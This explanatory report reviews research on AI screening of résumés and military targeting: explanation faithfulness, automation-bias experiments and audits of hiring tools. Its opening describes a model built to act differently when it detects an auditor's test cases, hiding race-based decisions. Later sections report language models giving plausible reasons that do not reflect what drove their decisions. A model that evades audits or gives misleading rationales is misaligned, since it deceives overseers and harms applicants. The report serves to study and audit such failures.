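Researchers had doubts about faithfulness before language models screened résumés. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that both methods study a model by running it on altered cases. Many of these cases look unlike any real person, so a program can learn to recognize them. Slack and colleagues combined such a detector with two models:

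e(x) = f(x) if the case looks real, and ψ(x) if it looks altered

The model *f* relied entirely on race, while *ψ* used only a harmless feature unrelated to race. The combined model *e* would therefore discriminate against real people but seem harmless to an auditor using LIME or SHAP.

One of their tests used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every defendant in the test set, although race had determined every defendant's actual result. Against SHAP, the trick removed race from first place in 84% of cases, or 67% when *ψ* used two harmless features. But the version used against SHAP matched the racist model's results for only 91% of real defendants, presumably because the detector misclassified some of them as altered cases.

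A dishonest vendor could use this trick, though the experiment is not evidence that any vendor has. An auditor can make it harder by submitting realistic cases. Two résumés that differ only in the name both look like ordinary applications, so a detector has little basis for telling them apart from real ones. *SHLIME* (2025) looks for a defense in the explanation methods.

### When explanation methods disagree

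Two methods may explain the same prediction differently, even if nobody intends to deceive. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens, using six methods and four datasets. One measure is the fraction of the most important features that two explanations share. A stricter one counts only shared features that have the same rank in both.

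Suppose one method ranks an applicant's top three features as experience, a certificate and a career gap, while another ranks them as the career gap, experience and college. The methods share two of three features, so they score 0.67 on the first measure. But they score 0 on the stricter measure because no feature has the same rank in both lists. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the stricter measure.

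Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. They separately surveyed people who worked with explanations, showing them pairs that conflicted and asking which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know what to do.

Later work suggests that many of these conflicts are only apparent. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods such as gradients and SHAP often compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect their results to match. They recommend that an engineer confirm that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and comparison cases, and have small approximation errors before reporting a real disagreement.

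*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare a recruiter from choosing between two explanations, but both could still be wrong.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests explanations against the models' behavior instead of against each other. On models of California house prices, SHAP and LIME each had a 6% rate of faithfulness violations. On models of wine quality, the rate was 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME. The wine data consists of 11 chemical measurements that are correlated, so it is harder to tell which one a model relied on. Features in hiring data, such as age, experience and seniority, are often correlated too, so the wine results may be the better guide for employers.

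### Heat maps for target recognition

Krishna and colleagues also compared explanations of a model that recognizes objects in ordinary photographs. LIME and SHAP largely agreed on which patches of an image mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. The gradient methods, which score individual pixels, agreed much less. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, was only 0.001. An analyst who saw both of these explanations would have little reason to trust either without further tests.

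These photographs did not come from drones or satellites, so the figures don't show how reliable heat maps are for military target recognition. An engineer could test that with the same kind of experiment, by placing the same tank in a desert, a forest and a parking lot and comparing the detector's scores. If the score dropped sharply in the parking lot, the detector relied partly on the background, and a heat map that highlighted only the tank would be unfaithful.

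The engineer could also train a detector on images that have a small mark in one corner whenever they show a tank. If hiding the mark lowered the score, a faithful map would highlight the mark. These tests would need to include the haze, camera angles and image quality that analysts face in practice, because a map that is faithful for clear images may not be faithful for poor ones.

### From a tested model to a product in use

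A hiring product includes much more than a language model. Eightfold's parser, for example, removes names before Match Score rates a résumé, so a test that changes only names might show no gap in the company's product. The experiment with colleges suggests that removing names may not be enough, but it does not show that Match Score infers race. Karvonen and Marks also tested models without the detailed job descriptions that real screening systems normally use, and vendors may since have replaced those models.

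Their results show that a language model can give neutral, believable reasons for a decision that the candidate's name influenced. An employer therefore can't treat such reasons as proof that a decision was fair. To measure how often a particular product gives such misleading reasons, someone would have to send paired applications through the whole system, using the employer's own prompt and threshold.

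Even then, the result would apply only to the traits and settings tested. Adding one company's description raised Mistral's racial gap from about 2 points to 11, so a vendor that finds no gap for one customer can't assume the same for the next. The vendor would also need to repeat the test after each model update.

Only the military, its contractors or an inspector with access could test a targeting system this way. They could change one entry in a resident's profile, such as the number of phones, and see whether the score changes. If it does, but the reasons on the analyst's screen don't include phones, the analyst has no way to know that the phone records need checking.

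## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Researchers give people AI recommendations, some of them wrong, and record what they decide. Tests on models alone cannot show how people will respond. An analyst may study the evidence and reject a bad target despite seeing a misleading reason for it, or may see a correct reason and approve the target without looking further.

Three outcomes of these experiments are easy to confuse. Trust is how reliable people say the advice is, or how readily they follow it. Accuracy is the share of their final decisions that are right. Error detection is the share of wrong recommendations that people reject. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) sorts the measures used in 100 user studies into six groups. The earlier reviews it summarizes also list trust and satisfaction separately from task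 performance.

Suppose a model gives the right advice in 85 of 100 cases. A recruiter who always follows it makes 85 correct decisions and catches none of the 15 errors. A second recruiter who rejects 10 of the wrong recommendations and 10 of the right ones also makes 85 correct decisions, but an applicant whom the model wrongly marked down has a chance only with this recruiter. A study that measured only trust would rate the first recruiter higher.

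### People and models together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gap in average performance was 0.23 times the typical spread of individual results (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

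Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analyzed 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but again worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Both results would hold if, for example, a person alone were right 70% of the time, the model alone 85% and the two together 80%. The advice would raise the person's accuracy by ten percentage points, but the pair would still be five points less accurate than the model alone.

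The second comparison comes from only 54 experiments, and results varied widely between them, so the averages predict little about any particular product. But they are evidence against the assumption that a human reviewer always makes a good model's decisions more accurate. An employer may still want a reviewer for other reasons, such as having someone who can answer for the decision, but that person needs to be able to recognize the model's mistakes.

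### Volunteers who screened résumés

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how a biased model affects the people it advises. They analyzed decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check.

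Participants first chose without advice. In later rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | Chance that most of the chosen candidates were White |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favoring White candidates | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% |

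When the bias was moderate, participants favored White candidates about as often as the model did. The recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. For well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favor White candidates when the model recommended only non-White ones than when they had no advice. People's stated trust in a model is therefore a poor measure of how much it influences them.

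The experiment measured influence rather than accuracy. Because the four candidates were about equally good, following the model was a convenient way to choose, and participants lost nothing by doing so. The results don't show that recruiters would pass over a clearly better applicant on a biased model's advice. But employers often choose among similar applicants, and if thousands of recruiters use the same biased model to break ties, the effect on the group it disfavors could be large.

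Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before the task. This test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with concepts such as high status, and employers use similar tests in bias training. These participants selected candidates who went against racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that training helps.

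A biased model may continue to influence people's decisions after it is removed. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its errors after they lost access to it. They also applied the bias to ambiguous cases. An employer that withdraws a faulty screening tool may therefore also need to check its recruiters' later decisions.

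### Professional recruiters and a model that is too good

The best evidence on professionals comes from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year of experience. He paid them their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew each person's actual result.

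He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with a model that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their model was. They practiced on 12 applications with feedback, eight of them with the model's help, and then judged 32 without feedback.

Recruiters with the better model judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. They also spent less time and effort on each application and were more likely to select the applicant the model recommended. More experienced recruiters drove these effects. Their independence helped them improve on the weaker model's advice but hurt their performance when the model was perfect.

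Popular accounts sometimes overstate the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all." Dell'Acqua's own summary compares only the better and weaker models.

A small mathematical model explains why better advice could lead to worse decisions. The AI gives each applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1. Its precision is *a*, where 1 means that the score is pure noise and higher values mean that it is more informative. If half of all applicants are good, the chance that this one is good is

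P(good | *s*) = *s*^(*a*−1) / [*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

Reading the application carefully has a cost *C* but always reveals the truth. The recruiter therefore reads it only if the chance of being wrong without reading is greater than *C*. With *C* = 0.2, the formula gives these results for two levels of precision:

| | Weaker AI (*a* = 1.5) | Stronger AI (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 65% | 75% |
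| Recruiter's certainty when the score is 0.85 | 70% | 85% |
| Applications not read carefully | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions by recruiter and AI together | 1.4% | 4% |

The stronger AI makes fewer mistakes, but the recruiter stops looking for them in many more cases. The effect would be less extreme in practice, because real recruiters cannot learn the truth just by reading a résumé. If the AI improved enough, the joint error rate would start to fall again, so the concern is AI that is good enough for people to stop checking but still makes mistakes that matter.

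Many language models may now be in that range for simple comparisons. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the relevant qualifications of the other and more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs. A recruiter reviewing its choices would encounter about one error in every 25 pairs, with nothing to mark which pair it was. Less clear-cut comparisons would probably produce more errors, and those errors would be harder to notice.

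### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments that presented a visual memory task as drone warfare. The first had 135 participants, mostly from a university, and the second had 423 online. Participants watched a fast series of eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried.

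A warning at the start reminded participants that errors could kill children. After they answered, a robot that had introduced itself as capable of making mistakes agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
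| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Firing decisions reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The participants' first answers were usually right, so most of the answers that the robot contradicted were correct, and changing them usually made them wrong. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement carried no information about whether they were right. If an inquiry asked an analyst in this position how certain they had been, the answer would be misleading.

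The robot's appearance made little difference in the second experiment. People changed 67.9% of their answers in response to a humanlike robot and 65.1% in response to a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box. A plainer interface is therefore unlikely to stop people from deferring too much to the machine.

Participants received no feedback, so they couldn't learn that the advice was worthless. This made some reliance reasonable, since a robot that claims it can process images might well remember them better than a person. Real analysts should know how their system performed in tests, but they may also go a long time without learning whether a particular target was correct. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble military target identification and call for studies with experts.

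They also suggest making people think before they see the advice, which reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment on meal planning. But participants in the drone task had already taken as long as they wanted and committed to an answer, and most still gave it up. Deciding first may help only if people can also recheck the evidence when the advice differs from their answer, and in the drone task they could no longer see the symbol.

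### Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), participants did have such evidence in the easier rounds. They were about 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

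Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, the chance of switching was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, so people paid little attention to the information that should have mattered most.

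Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak in switching as automation bias among people who know just enough about AI to be overconfident. But switching includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so the curve measures reliance rather than error. In their supplementary data, among people who had done poorly in practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

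Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because they include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, and estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

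The cadets also responded more sensibly to information about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two. This may reflect West Point's training in AI, but the study can't prove it because the groups differed in other ways. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common, and the cadets were better at the task from the start.

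Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They report similar rates for cadets (44.4%) and civilians (45.1%), and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. These rates are probably inflated. About 1,560 of the civilians' easier trials should have included AI advice, and Kahn and colleagues counted 1,592, so they seem to have included people who kept their answers because they were already right and the AI agreed with them.

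Professionals in combat have both rejected correct automated output and relied on faulty output. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as their combat system's correct identification of a civilian aircraft. Training people simply to distrust machines would have been the wrong response to that mistake. In 2003, two accidents with the Patriot air defense system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these partly to errors in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings.

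### What explanations add

None of the experiments on hiring and force described so far compared advice with and without an explanation. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded many that did through its Explainable AI program, which it announced in 2016. From 2017 to 2021, university and company teams tried to build models that were nearly as accurate as opaque ones but that users could understand and trust to the right degree. The teams also tested the explanations on people.

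In a 2021 retrospective on DARPA's Explainable AI program, its former manager David Gunning and colleagues reported that users generally preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help. Explanations that took too much effort to interpret could make performance worse. Some teams found explanations most useful when the AI was wrong. The teams used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be combined into a single effect size.

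Later research is also mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation. According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the designs that best reduce automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

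*AutoAnalysis* gives a more favorable result. People gained more from AI when it provided an explanation (*p* = 0.002). But this comparison is mostly between different experiments, which may have differed in tasks and participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as exploratory. The gain is relative to people working alone, so it could come from people following good advice more often, without getting better at catching bad advice. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded simple predictive models, so the result provides little evidence about a score like the one pymetrics gave.

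Dell'Acqua's model does not include explanations, but they are easy to add. Suppose an explanation points the recruiter to the one line of the résumé that matters and halves the effort of checking, from 0.2 to 0.1. With the stronger AI, the recruiter now checks every case with more than a 10% chance of a mistake, and joint errors fall from 4% to 1%. If an explanation instead only makes the AI seem more precise than it is, the recruiter checks fewer cases and makes more mistakes.

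This suggests why the effects of explanations vary so much. A recruiter can easily check "the applicant lacks a nursing license" against a résumé. "Poor title progression" sounds equally specific, but checking it would mean repeating much of the model's work. An analyst can compare "the vehicle has a gun barrel" with the image in seconds, whereas "his contacts resemble those of known militants" could take days to investigate. Language models sometimes give reassuring reasons that don't reflect how they made their choices. These are especially risky because the recruiter may check facts that are true but had little to do with the decision.

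### How far volunteers can stand in for professionals

Horowitz and Kahn defended sampling the general public by saying there was no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. Their later study with Samotin weakens that argument, since the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often. Vaccaro and colleagues found that paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Online samples may therefore make trained people's use of advice look worse than it is.

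Inattention could be part of the reason. In about 15% of Wilson and colleagues' original 2,300 trials, participants picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Wilson and colleagues removed these trials, but people who miss an obviously unsuitable résumé may not have read the others closely either. A recruiter who has to work with the person hired has more reason to be careful.

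Experience does not reliably protect people from relying too much on AI advice. In Wilson and colleagues' exploratory analysis, the model influenced participants with hiring experience no less than those without it. Dell'Acqua's participants were professional recruiters with money at stake, and they still put in less effort when the AI was better. His experiment is good evidence about attention in real recruiting, although recruiters on the job rarely learn whom they should have interviewed, and they judge much more than mathematical ability.

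The evidence is weaker for targeting. The cadets were future officers, but they were taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Fear, fatigue and danger to their own side could make officers more careful or more dependent on the machine. The seven-second limit imitates time pressure but not the strain of reviewing many files in one shift. Press reports suggest that some reviews in Gaza and Iran were very brief. Officers also work under superiors who may expect them to approve targets quickly. Kahn and colleagues point out that if their orders are to accept the model's output, the resulting errors come from the organization and not from an individual's automation bias.

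People may also describe their own reliance on AI inaccurately. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of a robot's advice in a military moral dilemma, participants often questioned the robot's moral judgment, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No one said they had followed it blindly. But Wilson and colleagues' participants also changed their choices in response to advice they considered poor, so an officer's sincere statement that the model was only one input doesn't establish how much it influenced the decision.

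Most of these experiments also test only whether people act on wrong advice, which is one form of automation bias. The other form is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this second form because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Failing to act may be the more common form in hiring. A recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list never sees the good applicant near the bottom and has no recommendation to question. An analyst who checks the targets that a system proposes may not notice that a school is missing from its list of protected sites.

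An employer or a military could measure both forms among its own staff by mixing cases with known answers into the normal workload. These could include good applicants whom the model has ranked low and, in training exercises, civilian buildings that the system has marked as targets. The share of these errors that reviewers catch would show how well the human check works at the speed and volume of the actual job, which experiments with volunteers cannot show.

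## Audits of hiring systems by their results

Planting test cases among real applications requires the employer's cooperation. Outside auditors often have only a record of who applied and who passed. They can use it to compare pass rates between groups of applicants, even if they know nothing about the model or how closely recruiters follow it.

### The four-fifths ratio

The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 60 of 200 applicants in one group pass a screening and 30 of 150 in another, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio is 0.67. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, generally regards a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, but calls this a rule of thumb. A low ratio can prompt an investigation or support a disparate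 impact claim, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law.

Small numbers can produce a low ratio by chance, so the gap also has to be statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues test this with

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A *z* of at least 1.96 counts as significant. In the example it is about 2.1, so the gap meets both conditions. If 6 of 20 applicants had passed in the first group and 3 of 15 in the second, the ratio would still be 0.67, but *z* would be only about 0.7. Adverse impact is therefore hard to establish for a job with few applicants, even if the screening is unfair.

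An auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing who was qualified, which makes it practical for systems already in use. But as *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out, equal ratios don't show that a system judged anyone's qualifications accurately. With enough applicants, a system that scored them at random would usually pass.

### One vendor, four million applications

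Bommasani and colleagues ran this test on pymetrics records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions. Researchers at pymetrics had already combined the data for all positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they did so. They then examined each position separately, because US guidelines define discrimination job by job.

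| Group | Pass rate, all positions combined | Ratio to the White rate | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |

Gaps between groups can cancel out when data from different positions are combined. Suppose a hiring system passes 80 of 100 White applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants for one position, and the reverse for another. Within each position, the ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher is 0.63, but in the combined data the system passes 130 of 200 applicants from each group, a ratio of 1.

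The positions with adverse impact received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have passed.

The games contain no names or college clubs, and pymetrics tries to remove gaps between groups from each model it builds, but some gaps remained. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps.

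With hundreds of positions, a few would fail the test by chance, so the percentages in the table include a statistical correction. Without it, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the analysis leaves out positions where fewer than 30 did. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they missed some adverse impact, though applicants who report their race may also differ from those who don't.

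### Rejected everywhere

Many people applied to several jobs that pymetrics screened. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the overall average, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, compared with about 1 in 6,000 under the same assumption. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate and again found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

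Part of the reason is that employers sometimes share a model. Bommasani and colleagues identified 42 models used by more than one company. An applicant to two companies that share a model gets the same score from both, with no second chance. Even different models reuse the same record of the applicant's gameplay, so one bad session can count against them many times.

Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejections clustered no more than chance would predict. But Kline, Rose and Walters designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and someone who suits few jobs will be rejected often even if employers judge independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants'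 quality, so their data shows that rejections cluster but not whether the rejected applicants could have done the jobs.

They could, however, find out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere, because the models always return the same score for the same gameplay. They had pymetrics run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, which gave usable results for 939 people. All of them passed at least 52 models, or about 11%, so any who had failed everywhere they applied would have passed some other models.

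Since people don't usually apply for hundreds of unrelated jobs, Bommasani and colleagues also limited each person to models that shared applicants with the ones that had actually assessed them, which left an average of 145 models per person. To bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, a person would have had to apply to 25 of these models, compared with 10 if the models had judged independently. Passing a model would only have put the application in front of a recruiter.

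The replay depended on the vendor's help, and it covers game-based tests from 2018 to 2022. Models that score résumés may behave differently.

### The same résumé under different names

Impact ratios compare groups of real applicants, whose qualifications may differ. Paired-résumé audits, like the test by Karvonen and Marks, remove that difference. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Black-sounding names.

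*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to 14 language models. The researchers took about 6,000 entry-level US job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should advance to a phone interview.

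| Models | Gap between White-sounding and Black-sounding names |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023 | 2.1 percentage points in favor of White-sounding names |
| Nine later models | 0.4 to 3.0 points in favor of Black-sounding names |
| Four later models | No significant gap |

Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.9 points. Of the 12 later models with results on gender, ten favored women, by up to 5.8 points, and two showed no gap.

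Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations and suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias caused it. They didn't test that explanation, and they included only one older model. The evidence about newer models is stronger, because the tests by Karvonen and Marks and by Arcuschin and colleagues also found bias in favor of Black and female candidates. The gaps may not be as small in real products. Gao and colleagues gave the models only the company, job title, location and date of each posting, and Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps after adding a detailed company description.

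An average gap can also hide how often a name changes the answer. Only pairs in which the two names get different answers affect the gap, and those that favor opposite groups cancel out. GPT-3.5-turbo favored the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and the Black-sounding name in 443, and the difference of 510 is 2.1% of all pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but most of these canceled out, leaving a gap of 3 percentage points. Some may reflect sensitivity to a particular name rather than race, but a candidate who loses an interview because of their name is still harmed, even if another candidate gains one.

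### Callbacks and salaries

A model that favors women for interviews may still suggest lower salaries for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. They wrote 12 versions of each résumé, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had each model act both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior personnel expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

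This does not contradict the callback results, because the models made a different decision and were given different cues. Male versions of the résumés included words such as "decisive," while female versions included words such as "empathetic." In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues swapped names and descriptions separately. In the recruiter role, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models but had no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini. The male-style descriptions raised it in every model and both roles. An audit that changed only names would have missed the effect of the descriptions, and might have found no gap in GPT-4o-mini.

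Differences by race were less consistent. In the recruiter role, GPT-3.5 gave significantly different salaries in 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups, while Llama did so in none.

Removing names doesn't guarantee equal results either. In Eightfold's test on anonymized résumés, Anzenberg and colleagues found that all nine general-purpose language models had an impact ratio below 0.8 for at least one combination of race and sex. The lowest ratio for Eightfold's own Match Score was 0.91, but Eightfold has an obvious interest in this comparison. The ratios don't show whether the gaps reflected real differences in qualifications, proxies for race and sex, or both.

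### Whether the scores measure qualifications

Audits of group differences don't measure a model's validity, meaning its ability to recognize a good candidate. Castleman and colleagues measured validity with résumés built from 186 job descriptions. They started with a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications, then removed one to three of these or added one to three preferred ones. The model could pick a candidate or decline to choose.

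| Model | Picked the better candidate, one qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The ranges reflect which of two language models had written the résumés. For most models, more than 90% of errors were cases in which the model chose no candidate, so the low figures do not show a preference for weaker candidates. A recruiter could decide those cases, but a product that must rank everyone cannot leave them undecided.

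When two candidates were equally qualified and differed only in signs of race or gender, the right answer was to decline to choose, but most models did so less than 90% of the time. Some described the candidates as equal and then gave an unfounded reason to prefer one, such as better formatting when the résumés had similar formatting. When Castleman and colleagues required a choice, the models generally picked White men least often, though GPT-5 picked each group at almost the same rate.

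A model can rank candidates well and still break ties in favor of one group. Random scores produce equal ratios but no useful ranking. An audit therefore needs to test both the ranking and the ratios.

Employers should also expect worse results in practice. On real résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average. And these tests measure only whether a model recognizes qualifications listed in a job description, not whether those qualifications predict good work.

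### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits by results since July 5, 2023, the date the city gave in *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

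The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that considers the score one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply. A missing audit therefore doesn't prove a violation, a situation that earlier researchers called "null compliance." For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for published audits because the city keeps no public collection. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

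Of these audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. A higher ratio does not rule out a disparity in who gets selected. For tools that give scores, the law bases the ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 16 of them are men, the ratio for women at that cutoff is 0.25.

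An employer may also publish an audit of data that a vendor pooled from many companies, even if little or none of it comes from the employer's own applicants. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance does not separate results by position, so an audit can hide gaps like those they found at pymetrics. Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data. Gerchick and colleagues found that some had generated applicants' scores at random, so those audits did not test the tool.

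Missing data is more common. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, which could change the results. Suppose 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black pass, compared with 50% of White applicants, so the ratio of the two pass rates is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not report their race. If all 50 were Black and failed, the pass rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 were Black and passed, the rate would be 63%, higher than the White rate.

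Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the applicants with unknown traits are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these applicants resembled those with known traits, the figure would be 28%. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that the city's rules, though not the law itself, also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

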